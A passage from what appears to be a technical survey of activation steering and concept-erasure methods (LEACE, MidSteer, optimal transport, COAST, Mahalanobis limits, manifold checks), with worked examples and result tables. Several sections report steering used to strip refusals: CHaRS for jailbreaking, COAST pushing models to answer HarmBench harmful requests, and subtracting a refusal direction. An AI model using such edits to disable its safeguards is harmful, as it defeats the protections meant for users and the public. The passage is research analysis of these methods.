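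Despite this guarantee, a nonlinear classifier may still find the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can remain informative when judged by how well it ranks pairs of examples. For example, one group could usually score slightly higher than the other, while a few very low scores in that group make the two averages equal.

The solution has three steps. LEACE first whitens the activations, which means subtracting their mean and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates correlate. In these new coordinates it removes the direction of the difference between the two groups' averages. It then reverses the whitening. For a concept that is either present or absent, and activations with mean zero, the three steps reduce to a single edit:

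δ = −[(sᵀΣ⁻¹h) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)] s

Here s is the unnormalized difference between the groups' averages. LEACE and direction removal both move each activation along s, but they set the distance differently. Direction removal uses the activation's dot product with s, whereas LEACE uses its dot product with Σ⁻¹s, which discounts variation unrelated to the concept.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with two coordinates. The first coordinate and the label are each +1 or −1 at random, independently of each other, and the second coordinate is their sum. Only the second coordinate correlates with the label, so direction removal sets it to zero, for an average squared change of 2. The label equals the second coordinate minus the first, so LEACE can subtract just the label from the second coordinate. This makes the second coordinate a copy of the first, for an average squared change of 1.

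The saving can be larger. In the running example, suppose that s lies along (1, 1). Direction removal subtracts (h₁ + h₂)/2 from both coordinates, and the average squared change is 5. LEACE subtracts (h₁ + 9h₂)/10 from both, and the average is 1.8. Direction removal is provably the shortest edit that brings every activation's reading to zero. LEACE can change the activations less because it only makes the readings uncorrelated with the concept, and they still vary.

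An editor who knows every activation's label can do at least as well as one who doesn't, and often better. Belrose and colleagues show that the best edit in this case adds a constant vector to each group's activations, chosen so that the group's average equals the overall average. This is ordinary steering by addition, with a multiple of s that depends on the label.

To see whether a smaller change does less damage, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models. They compared LEACE with SAL, which also achieves linear erasure but uses an orthogonal projection and ignores correlations between features. In LLaMA 7B, the average number of bits needed to predict one byte of text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. A predictor that used only the frequency of each token would need 2.90. LEACE did less damage than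 SAL in all seven models, although it left three of them worse than the frequency predictor. Erasing random directions had little or no effect, so much of the remaining damage probably comes from losing the part-of-speech information.

Unlike SAL, LEACE can lengthen activations, and at certain layers of some models they grew until the computation failed. Each edit was minimal at its own layer, but that did not guarantee anything about the edits' combined effect. Belrose and colleagues solved this by mixing in some of SAL's projection whenever the edit would have increased the total variance.

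### Why the cost matrix stops mattering

Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE minimises the average of δᵀMδ for every choice of M, not only for squared length. This is surprising because, for a single activation, the direction of the edit that minimises δᵀMδ depends on M.

To see why it holds, suppose that squared movement costs α₁ along the first coordinate and α₂ along the second. The average cost of a rule is

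α₁E[δ₁²] + α₂E[δ₂²]

The first row of A and the first entry of b determine the edited first coordinate. The condition requires this coordinate to have no covariance with the concept, whatever happens to the second, so the problem separates into one problem per coordinate. In each, the weight M gives the coordinate multiplies the whole quantity being minimised, so it does not affect the solution. If M has off-diagonal entries, rotating the axes removes them and the same argument applies.

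The condition on a single activation, δ₁ + δ₂ = −2, does not separate in this way. Either coordinate can supply the reduction, so how heavily we weight changes to each coordinate determines how much comes from each. In erasure, by contrast, if the first coordinate correlates with the concept, no change to the second can remove that correlation.

The matrix Σ appears in the solution even when we minimize plain squared length, which does not depend on Σ. It appears because it describes how well the coordinates predict one another. Choosing between length and Mahalanobis distance therefore makes no difference to linear erasure. Belrose and colleagues note that M can also be chosen to approximate the KL divergence locally. But their proof uses the same M for every activation, so it does not cover a measure of the edit's size that varies between activations.

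### From erasing a concept to switching it

Gaintseva and colleagues prove that ordinary direction removal is the same as LEACE when activations are standardised, meaning that they have mean zero and Σ = I. In that case, the term Σ⁻¹s in the formula for δ is just s, so both methods move an activation by the same amount. Real activations are not standardised, and that accounts for the entire gap between 5 and 1.8 in the running example.

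Erasure may also be the wrong goal for a safety edit. To refuse dangerous requests, a model has to distinguish them from harmless ones, so erasing the difference could stop it from refusing. Gaintseva and colleagues therefore study switching, which changes activations that represent one concept so that they represent another.

The simplest version, LEACE-Switch, reverses the sign of the covariance between the activations and the concept. It does this by doubling the LEACE edit. For standardised activations, the result is a reflection, h − 2(h·s)s, with s scaled to length one. But a reflection swaps the two sides, so a rule that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses.

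MidSteer, their more general method, avoids this. Let a₁ be the covariance of the activations with the source concept's label, and a₂ their covariance with the target concept's label. MidSteer finds the least average squared change after which the edited activations have covariance a₂ with the source label. For one pair of concepts and activations with mean zero, the edit is

δ = [(a₁ᵀΣ⁻¹h) / (a₁ᵀΣ⁻¹a₁)] (a₂ − a₁)

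The fraction measures how strongly the source concept is present, and the edit moves the activation from source towards target in proportion to it. If a₂ is zero, the formula becomes LEACE. As before, the choice of M makes no difference, because the condition applies to each coordinate separately.

Gaintseva and colleagues applied these methods at every attention layer of Llama-2-7B-chat to replace the concept "horse" with "motorcycle". They used 80 question templates, such as how to clean or transport something, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how much it was about a given concept. They multiplied each edit by a strength, which in theory must be 2 for a complete switch with reflection or LEACE-Switch, and 1 with MidSteer.

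| Method | Strength | Horse prompts: horse | Horse prompts: motorcycle | Motorcycle prompts: motorcycle | Cow prompts: cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 9.8 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Reflection | 2 | 2.2 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Reflection | 3 | 1.4 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 9.3 |
| LEACE-Switch | 2 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| LEACE-Switch | 3 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| MidSteer | 1 | 9.7 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
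| MidSteer | 2 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| MidSteer | 3 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| MidSteer | 5 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 7.8 |

MidSteer at strength 3 made the switch almost completely and did not affect motorcycle prompts. But the theorem proves that the edit is minimal and meets the condition on covariance only at strength 1, and at that strength the model kept writing about horses. In an image generator, strength 1 was enough to make the switch.

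Stronger edits also affected related concepts. When Gaintseva and colleagues replaced the concept of dogs with cats at strength 5, the scores of answers about wolves fell from 9.5 to 6.3 for wolves and rose from 0 to 3.9 for cats. Answers about legislators hardly changed.

They also tried switching toxicity to helpfulness. On prompts that tend to draw toxic text from Llama-2-7B-chat, MidSteer at strength 5 lowered the average toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, with no loss of helpfulness and no decline on four unrelated concepts. LEACE-Switch at the same strength lowered it to 0.346. Ordinary steering left toxicity at 0.380 and reduced the helpfulness score from 0.117 to 0.029. MidSteer had no such advantage on Qwen2.5-14B, where toxicity began at 0.265 and the best results were 0.245 for MidSteer and 0.244 for LEACE-Switch. To test general ability, they compared the wording of answers to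 MMLU questions before and after the edit, which does not show whether the answers remained correct.

### Moving one distribution onto another

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the least total cost. For steering, the source could be the activations on prompts where a model behaves badly, and the target those where it behaves well. The task is to find a map T that minimises

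E‖T(h) − h‖² over the source, subject to T(h) having the target's distribution

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, describe this as the "least disruptive" way of aligning the two distributions. If both are Gaussian, with means m₁ and m₂, the solution is

T(h) = m₂ + A(h − m₁)

where A is a symmetric matrix that reshapes the source's spread to match the target's. Suppose the source has covariance diag(9, 1), as in the running example, and the target diag(4, 1). Then A is diag(2/3, 1), which narrows the first coordinate's standard deviation from 3 to 2. If the two covariances are equal, A is the identity and the map adds m₂ − m₁ to every activation. Steering by the difference of averages is therefore optimal transport between two distributions that have the same shape.

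Transport requires much more than erasure. LEACE makes the averages of two groups equal and leaves other differences in place if they do not affect linear prediction. Transport must also reproduce the target's spread, correlations and any clusters. This could help if later layers respond badly to unusual combinations. But the two sets of prompts may differ in ways unrelated to safety. If the unsafe prompts are mostly about chemistry and the safe ones mostly about cooking, a perfect transport map will make the edited activations resemble those for cooking.

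Several matrices M can give the source the right covariance, since one could reshape it correctly and then reflect it in one of its axes. We therefore choose the matrix that minimizes the cost, and different costs generally lead to different maps.

Abdullaev and colleagues argue that a single Gaussian is too simple, because a concept such as harmfulness takes different forms in different contexts. Their method, CHaRS, sorts the source and target activations into clusters and matches the clusters' centres so that the shifts between them are small overall. The matching is soft, so one source cluster can be matched partly to several target clusters. A new activation then moves by a weighted average of the shifts between matched centres, with the most weight on nearby source clusters. CHaRS does not account for differences in shape between clusters, and it averages over possible destinations,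 so it only approximates the map with the smallest overall change.

CHaRS was tested on models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. In jailbreaking, which aims to overcome a model's refusals, it succeeded more often than standard steering and preserved general language ability. It also reduced toxic text more than earlier methods, without raising perplexity. These results support edits that adapt to the input, but they do not isolate the benefit of minimising transport cost, because standard steering also differs from CHaRS in applying the same shift to every input.

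Fitting maps one layer at a time also leaves out each map's effect on later layers, which Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) blame for unintended shifts on new inputs. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, they instead train the maps for all layers together to minimise the total mismatch between edited and target activations. With only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, they reduced toxic output from Gemma2-2B by a factor of 5.5. However, their maps rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so the maps do not match the correlations between coordinates.

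A transport map also minimises change only over the source distribution, so we can't infer how it will affect a prompt from neither set, such as an arithmetic problem. Dalili and colleagues found that several strong steering methods made models more truthful but substantially less accurate on MMLU and GSM8K. Their method uses a related form of transport on the sphere and adds a gate, which weakens or switches off the edit when a prompt's activation is unlike the examples used to fit the map. Across four models, it outperformed earlier methods in nearly all tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and detoxification, and largely preserved performance on unrelated tasks.

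## Weighting the change by how activations usually vary

Measuring an edit by its length treats equal steps in all directions the same, but natural activations vary far more along some directions than others. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports these variances at layer 25 on nine tasks, after subtracting the mean activation. With the direction of a truth probe excluded, the direction of greatest variance accounted for 27% of the total on average. If a thousand dimensions shared the variance equally, each would account for 0.1%.

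Two choices of M account for how activations usually vary, and they lead to nearly opposite edits. Nguyen and colleagues set M to Σ, which penalizes movement more along directions where activations are usually large. The Mahalanobis distance sets M to Σ⁻¹ (for activations with mean zero), which penalizes movement along those directions less.

### From unknown features to a cost matrix

Suppose later layers read some feature of the activation as fᵀh, where f is the feature's direction. An edit δ changes that reading by fᵀδ, so Nguyen and colleagues' collateral damage, with f ranging over the non-target features, is

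E[(fᵀδ)²] = δᵀ E[ffᵀ] δ

This is a quadratic cost with M = E[ffᵀ]. Computing M would require a list of the model's features, which nobody has, so Nguyen and colleagues replace the unknown f with activations h. They run the model on ordinary web text, collect 100,000 token activations at each place they intend to edit, scale each one to length one, and average hhᵀ to get Σ.

The substitution makes sense if activations are sums of feature directions,

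h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

where each aᵢ is the strength of a feature on a given token. If the strengths have mean zero and do not correlate, Σ is the sum of E[aᵢ²]fᵢfᵢᵀ, and the cost becomes the sum of E[aᵢ²](fᵢᵀδ)². Each feature's change then counts in proportion to how often and how strongly the feature is active. The target feature is in this sum too, but under these assumptions it does no harm, because every edit that meets the success condition changes the target's reading by the same amount.

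### Opposite edits in the running example

In the running example, Σ = diag(9, 1), q = (1, 1) and ρ = −2. With M = Σ, the vector M⁻¹q is (1/9, 1), and scaling it to meet the condition gives

δ = (−0.2, −1.8)

With M = Σ⁻¹, the vector M⁻¹q is (9, 1), and the edit is

δ = (−1.8, −0.2)

The table compares them with the shortest edit.

| Edit | Minimises | Length | Cost under Σ | Cost under Σ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
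| (−1, −1) | length | 1.41 | 10 | 1.11 |
| (−0.2, −1.8) | Σ | 1.81 | 3.6 | 3.24 |
| (−1.8, −0.2) | Σ⁻¹ | 1.81 | 29.2 | 0.4 |

All three edits lower the probe's reading by 2. The edit that minimises the Σ cost barely changes the first coordinate, the rationale being that the model uses it heavily. It moves the second by 1.8 standard deviations, which could give it a value the later layers rarely receive. The Mahalanobis edit moves the coordinates by only 0.6 and 0.2 standard deviations, so the result looks ordinary, but almost all of the change is in the first coordinate, which varies most. If that coordinate represented whether a text was in French or English, this edit would lower the unsafe reading by making the text seem more French.

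The two measures therefore capture different kinds of harm. The Σ cost measures how much an edit changes information the model often represents, while the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the change is compared with natural variation. An edit can have a low Σ cost and a large Mahalanobis distance, or the reverse.

Both measures can also underrate important changes. The Σ measure gives a low score to disturbing a rarely active feature, however much depends on that feature when it is active. This is a problem for safety, since a feature that detects requests for a dangerous pathogen would hardly ever be active in ordinary web text. Nguyen and colleagues note that the reference text can reflect an editor's priorities, so adding such requests to it would raise the score for disturbing that feature. The Σ⁻¹ measure gives a low score to any change within the usual range, including one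 that replaces true information with false.

The Σ cost also depends on the units in which a network stores its information. If a network stored the first coordinate at a third of its present size and tripled every weight that reads it, the network would compute exactly what it did before. But both coordinates would now have variance 1, so Σ would be the identity, and the probe's direction would be (3, 1). The edit with the lowest Σ cost would then be (−0.6, −0.2). In the old units that is (−1.8, −0.2), which is the edit that minimises the Mahalanobis distance in either set of units. Normalisation steps in a real transformer restrict this kind of rescaling, but the example shows that the Σ cost assumes the network writes information in the same directions along which later layers read it. Σ describes the directions of writing, but collateral damage depends on the directions of reading, and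 these can differ.

Researchers on counterfactual explanations mostly divide by variance, because they want suggestions that could describe a real person. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) describes adding a Mahalanobis term to the search so that suggestions follow the correlations between features. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) replaced Euclidean distance with a Mahalanobis distance centred between the applicant and the average of the data. On four datasets, the resulting counterfactuals had more near neighbours with the desired outcome, and no other measure of quality became significantly worse. This is good evidence that the method makes counterfactuals more plausible, but someone editing activations also needs to know how the change affects the rest of the model's computation.

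### When the average activation is large

The running example has mean zero, and real activations often do not. If μ is their mean, then

Σ = covariance + μμᵀ

so the Σ cost includes an extra charge of (μᵀδ)² for moving along the mean. Suppose the activations in the running example had mean (0, 4) and the same variances as before. Σ would be diag(9, 17), and the least costly edit would be about (−1.31, −0.69) instead of (−0.2, −1.8). Most of the change would now fall on the first coordinate. The Mahalanobis distance normally uses the covariance, in which case its answer would stay the same.

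We can work out how much the mean contributes to Σ from the average cosine between activations. For vectors of length one, the diagonal entries of Σ add up to 1, and the average cosine between two independent draws equals the squared length of the mean activation. If the average cosine were 0.85, the mean would account for 85% of that total and variation around it for the other 15%.

Values this high are common. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model across five families, with a sharp drop in the last two layers of most families. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), the average cosine in three code models never fell below 0.74 at any layer, and the researchers subtracted the mean before making any comparison. But *Rethinking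 Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), using the last activation of each prompt, found average cosines of only about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, compared with about 0.8 in a Pythia model. Tokens from the same prompt tend to be more alike, so the average also depends on which tokens are compared.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that a few tokens with very large activations can also dominate an uncentred matrix. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by scaling every activation to length one, but scaling does not remove a direction that the activations share.

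It is hard to say whether a shared direction deserves such protection. A component that is the same in every activation carries no information about the current input, but later layers may still rely on it as a constant, and disturbing it could then affect everything they compute. Σ is the same whether or not later layers rely on the component, so it cannot be used to tell the two cases apart.

### How COAST searches for an edit

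Nguyen and colleagues call their method COAST, short for collateral-damage minimizing activation steering. Let s be the steering direction and h the activation, both scaled to length one, and let γ be the cosine the edited activation should have with s. COAST looks for the x that solves

minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h) subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and sᵀx = γ

Without the first condition, the general formula would give the answer directly, with q = s and ρ = γ − sᵀh. But that condition fixes the length, which rules out most of the points the formula could return. The permitted points form a smaller sphere around s, like a line of latitude around the pole of a globe, and the method has to search along that sphere.

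The search starts at the permitted point nearest to h, which is the point Slerp gives. It computes the direction in which the weighted size of the change falls fastest, removes any part that would alter the length or the cosine, and moves a short way along an arc in the remaining direction. It can repeat these steps as often as needed, and every point it visits has the required length and cosine. At the end it restores the activation's original length.

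If Σ is a multiple of the identity, the cost is squared length and the starting point is already the answer, so COAST and Slerp coincide. They also coincide if the editor wants to limit the damage to the worst-affected feature and knows only that the other features lie at right angles to s. The worst-affected direction is the one in which the edit moves the activation sideways, so the best edit keeps that sideways movement short, as Slerp does. Nguyen and colleagues show that the answer stays the same if the features overlap slightly with s. Length is therefore a defensible cost for an editor who wants a worst-case guarantee, while Σ suits one who cares about average damage and trusts the reference text.

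### A counterexample to global convergence

Nguyen and colleagues state a theorem that, from this starting point, following the cost downhill in infinitely small steps always reaches the best permitted point. The theorem allows any Σ that never assigns a negative cost. But it fails in three dimensions. Let the first coordinate lie along s, and take

Σ =
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
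| 0 | 0 | 10 |

with h = (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and γ = 0.5. The permitted points form a circle on which the first coordinate is 0.5. The search starts at (0.5, 0.866, 0), where the cost is about 7.87. By symmetry the cost has no slope there, and it rises in both directions along the circle, so the search never moves. The best point is on the opposite side, at (0.5, −0.866, 0), where the cost is about 3.19. Getting there would mean passing through points that cost about 12.5.

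This happens because the entry 1.5 reduces the weighted size of a change that raises the first coordinate and lowers the second. The edit has to raise the first coordinate by 1.3. Without the fixed length, the weighted change would be smallest if the second coordinate fell by 1.95, from 0.6 to −1.35. The permitted point closest to that value has a second coordinate of −0.866, but Slerp gives the point on the side nearest to h, where the second coordinate is positive.

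The proof in the appendix adds an assumption that excludes certain degenerate cases, but the counterexample satisfies it, so the gap seems to be elsewhere. The proof subtracts γs from x, which leaves a vector that must be at right angles to s. It then applies known results about minimising a quadratic over a whole sphere, which do not include the right-angle requirement. Dropping that requirement is harmless if Σ has no cross terms between s and the other directions. For example, if the 1.5 is replaced by zero, the quadratic is 6.83 at the starting point and 8.91 at the opposite point, so the search begins at the best point.

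Nguyen and colleagues reduce the problem to finding the roots of an equation in one unknown. Checking every root guarantees the best answer, but they consider this exact method of limited practical use and prefer the approximate search, which is faster.

The COAST experiments depend little on the theorem because they take only one step. They divide Σ by its largest eigenvalue, which is the penalty for a unit movement in the most heavily penalized direction, then use a step size of 0.3. If we ignore the adjustments that maintain the two conditions, this step removes 60% of the unwanted movement along that direction, but only 0.6% along a direction penalized a hundredth as much. If the mean dominates Σ, COAST in this form is roughly Slerp with less movement along the mean.

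### Large gains over addition, small ones over Slerp

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. They tried to make the models comply with harmful requests, the reverse of a safety edit. The steering direction was the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and they edited activations at two places in every layer. "Success" is the share of requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, that the steered model answered. They measured side effects with six general tests, each shortened to 100 questions.

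COAST's accuracy was up to 20% higher than simple vector addition's at equal success rates, and its success rate was up to 30% higher than Angular Steering's. Its results were much closer to Slerp's. The table gives percentages averaged over all steering strengths.

| Model | Slerp: success | COAST: success | Slerp: accuracy | COAST: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
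| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |

Slerp does not use Σ, so most of the advantage over addition must come from something the two methods share. Both keep the activation's length fixed, and both set a separate target for each token by multiplying γ by the absolute value of the activation's current cosine with s. An activation with no component along s therefore does not move, whereas addition pushes every token equally. The adaptive target may matter more than the fixed length, since Aparin and Gaintseva found that addition did less damage than rotation when they chose the strength of the addition separately for each token.

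Arithmetic may be an exception to the close result between COAST and Slerp. COAST scored higher on GSM8K in all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but in only 9 of 20 comparisons on the other five tests. With 100 questions per test, differences this small could easily be due to chance. A larger test would still be worthwhile, because O'Brien and colleagues saw some of the worst damage from steering in arithmetic.

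The averages may understate what Σ contributes, because they include weak settings at which the edit changes little and because a single step leaves most of the Slerp edit in place. Nguyen and colleagues attribute Slerp's occasional wins to steps that were too large. COAST generated text only 0.9% to 4% more slowly than the unsteered models.

The evidence that the Σ cost predicts harm comes from plotting it against accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B, using vector addition and COAST at various strengths. The correlation was below −0.9 on every test. But stronger edits tend to lower accuracy and have a higher cost under almost any measure, so plain squared length might have correlated just as well. A more informative test would compare equally successful edits with different Σ costs. The comparison with Slerp comes closest to this, and it showed only small differences in accuracy.

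### The Mahalanobis distance as a limit on strength

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use the Mahalanobis distance to decide how far to push an activation. They chose it over Euclidean distance because they expected activations to vary little along the direction of the concept, so that even a short push could take them outside their usual range.

The method measures how far activations from prompts where the model already shows the desired behaviour lie from their mean, using Mahalanobis distance. The threshold is the distance that 95% of them fall within. To steer a new activation, the method adds the largest multiple of the steering vector that keeps the result inside the threshold, found by solving one quadratic equation. If no multiple brings the activation inside, it uses the one that comes closest.

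This differs from minimising the edit's Mahalanobis norm because the distance applies to the edited activation rather than to the edit, and because the steering vector fixes the edit's direction in advance. In the running example, the method could shorten or lengthen a push along (−1, −1) but could not turn it into (−1.8, −0.2).

Vogels and colleagues also measure the distance only within the leading directions of variation, keeping enough of them to cover 40% of the variance. They do this because distances become unreliable in high dimensions, and their tests on one model gave the best results when they kept 30% to 42% of the variance. However, this discards the directions in which activations vary least, where the full Mahalanobis distance penalizes movement most. An edit could move an activation far along one of these directions without changing the measured distance.

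Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. In free text, it corrected 43% to 64% of the answers that had lacked the desired behaviour, depending on the model, while addition at a fixed strength of 1 corrected 26% to 41%. Perplexity was slightly higher than with addition in all six models. They report average strengths for only one model. The method's average strength was also higher than addition's there, so the extra success may come simply from stronger steering.

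They also compared it with MERA, which adds just enough of the steering vector to bring a linear reading up to a threshold, making the shortest edit that reaches it. On one set of harmful and harmless instructions, MERA often produced gibberish, with perplexity as high as 27.5, while the Mahalanobis limit kept perplexity below 8 in every model. The comparison may be unfair to MERA, because Vogels and colleagues set its threshold on a dataset of spam text messages and used it for every other task. That threshold may have been wrong for these instructions, in which case even the shortest edit to reach it would be too long.

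### Where trained steering vectors end up

Another way to compare Σ with Σ⁻¹ is to train steering vectors to improve a model's performance, without building in a preference for any direction, and see which directions result. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. They froze the original model and trained one vector per layer so that the steered model would imitate a copy trained with reinforcement learning. On most tasks, these fixed vectors recovered more than 85% of the copy's improvement.

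The vectors lay mostly outside the directions in which activations vary most. On four scientific topics, only 1% to 2% of their squared length was in the top tenth of directions by variance, compared with 10% for a random vector. When Cai and colleagues confined the vectors to the top 30% of directions, accuracy did not improve meaningfully. The Σ cost would produce this pattern because it penalizes edits along high-variance directions, whereas the Mahalanobis cost would favor the opposite. The pattern also fits Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that turns towards high-variance directions did more harm.

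Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern in full reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. In runs that eventually collapsed, the resulting shift in activations became increasingly concentrated in the highest-variance tenth of directions, starting before scores fell. To test whether this was only a symptom of the collapse, they removed the part of the training signal that pointed along those directions. Training then remained stable, and scores continued to rise. Removing random, middle-variance or low-variance directions instead gave results close to those of training with nothing removed.

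These experiments favour Σ over Σ⁻¹, at least for improving reasoning. They do not include edits that remove unsafe behaviour, and training that goes wrong over thousands of steps may differ from a single edit that goes too far. Variance is also only an indirect guide to harm, because activations can vary a lot along a direction that does not affect the output, and vice versa. For this reason, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) weights the change by the Fisher matrix instead.

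## Staying among the activations the model naturally produces

A mean and a covariance matrix can only describe natural activations as a stretched ball, but real activations can have other shapes. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages form a loop in weekday order. The overall mean falls inside the loop, where none of the seven averages lie, yet activations near it have the smallest Mahalanobis distance and so count as the most typical.

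Suppose for simplicity that the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and that an edit moves an activation in a straight line from Monday halfway to Thursday. The edited activation is 0.22 from the centre, and its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 0.10, compared with 2 for each actual day. It therefore seems more typical than any of the days, although it is far from all of them.

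On-manifold edits therefore need a better description of where natural activations are, and researchers use the term for several different tests.

### Four meanings of "on-manifold"

The strictest test is whether some prompt produces exactly the edited activation. A looser test is whether the edited activation is close to any of the activations recorded while running the model on many texts. This test correctly rejects the centre of the circle. However, the distance to the nearest recorded activation depends on how many were recorded, and in thousands of dimensions even a new natural activation may be far from all of them. An experimenter therefore has to compare this distance with the usual distances between natural activations. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) does something similar, dividing the distance by the 95th percentile of distances between pairs of recorded points.

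A third approach fits a flat patch to the natural activations around a point. The experimenter finds the point's nearest recorded neighbours and keeps the few directions in which they vary most. Xu and colleagues estimated that 15 to 23 directions were enough for the personas, or characters, that three language models could adopt. An edit counts as on-manifold if it stays within the patch. This works only for short edits, because the manifold may curve away from the patch. On the circle, the patch at Monday is the tangent line. A step of length 0.1 along it ends 0.005 from the circle, but a step of length 1 ends 0.41 away.

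The last meaning of "on-manifold" is high density. Artelt and Hammer used this test for counterfactual explanations, and here we apply it to the density p(h) of natural activations. In the running example, suppose the activations are Gaussian and the density threshold admits 95% of them. From (3, 1), all three edits that lower the probe's reading by 2 pass: the shortest edit, the one that minimises the Σ cost, and the one that minimises the Mahalanobis norm. From (0, −1), the edit (−0.2, −1.8) fails and the other two pass. The same edit can therefore be on-manifold for one activation and off-manifold for another. When several edits pass, we still need a cost to choose among them.

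An activation can also have high density without being typical. If activations had 2,048 independent Gaussian coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density would be highest at the mean, but nearly all activations would be about 45 units from it. An edit that moved an activation to the mean would raise its density while making it unlike any activation the model produces.

### No prompt produces the edited activation

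A steered activation is almost never exactly reachable by a prompt. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length, so prompts can produce only finitely many activations at any layer. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing exactly on one of them.

Real steering vectors are not random, however. Experimenters compute them from the same weights that produce the natural activations, so a coincidence might be built in. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that it almost surely is not. They compare a steered activation h̃ on one prompt with a natural activation h′ on another, and write the squared distance between them as a function of the model's weights θ:

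g(θ) = ‖h̃(θ) − h′(θ)‖²

The two activations coincide only if g(θ) = 0. If the functions inside the network are real-analytic, meaning that each equals its Taylor series near every point, then g is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. So if g is nonzero for even one setting of the weights, the activations coincide with probability zero when the weights are drawn at random. Mishra and colleagues construct such a setting for steering vectors that are the difference between two averages, each taken over a set of at least two prompts. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability of a coincidence for at least one pair is also zero.

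Someone could choose a steering vector that moves one prompt's activation exactly onto another's. Mishra and colleagues show that if the steering continues, the two sequences of activations almost surely separate again at the next token.

These results assume smooth activation functions, such as tanh or GELU, and initial weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution. They extend to trained models because Nikolaou and colleagues had already proved that different prompts almost surely have different activations, and that this remains true after any finite number of training steps. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not cover the rounding that computers do, but the experiments gave similar results on a model with its weights rounded to 4 bits.

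To check the theorem, Mishra and colleagues used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries each token in the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the right activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. In three models with roughly half a billion to one billion parameters, it recovered the prompts from their natural activations. The researchers then subtracted the refusal direction on 10 harmful requests and added an "evil" persona vector on 10 other prompts. SipIt could not match even the first token of any of these prompts.

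When they chose the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt, sometimes with minor differences, and the model gave its unsteered answer to it. The steered activations were therefore closer to those of the original prompt than to those of any alternative the search considered, even when the steering was strong.

SipIt only considers prompts of the original length, so a further experiment used longer ones. It placed up to 64 harmful questions, each with a steered answer, before a harmful request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added. The model can therefore reach similar behaviour through natural activations, but these lie in a different part of the space from the steered ones.

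The theorem also applies to an edit a billionth as long as the activation, which nobody would expect to cause harm. Exact reachability therefore cannot separate damaging edits from harmless ones. A useful test has to measure how far an activation is from natural ones, because later layers may respond badly to unfamiliar activations, for instance through pathways that natural inputs never use. Mishra and colleagues leave activations that nearly match natural ones to later work.

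### Adding noise to an edit and removing it

Image editors can repair an unrealistic picture by adding some noise to it, then using a generative model trained on real pictures to remove the noise. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to activations. Its Generative Latent Prior (GLP) is a diffusion model trained on one billion activations recorded at a middle layer of a Llama model as it processed web text.

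Training begins by standardising each activation. With z the standardised activation, n random Gaussian noise and t a number between 0 and 1, the noisy version is

z_t = (1 − t)z + tn

The network takes z_t and t as input and learns to predict n − z, the direction from the activation to the noise. A perfect prediction would recover the activation in one step, since z_t − t(n − z) = z. But many activations could have produced the same z_t, and the network learns to predict the average of their directions, so a single step would give an average of the possible activations. GLP instead takes many small steps, predicting the direction again after each, to reach one plausible activation.

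To correct an edit, Luo and colleagues add the steering vector to the activation, standardise the result, and mix it with noise at t = 0.5. They then remove the noise in about 20 steps and reverse the standardisation. GLP receives neither the original activation nor any information about the intended behaviour, so it can preserve the edit only to the extent that the edit is still detectable through the noise.

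### How closely GLP matches natural activations

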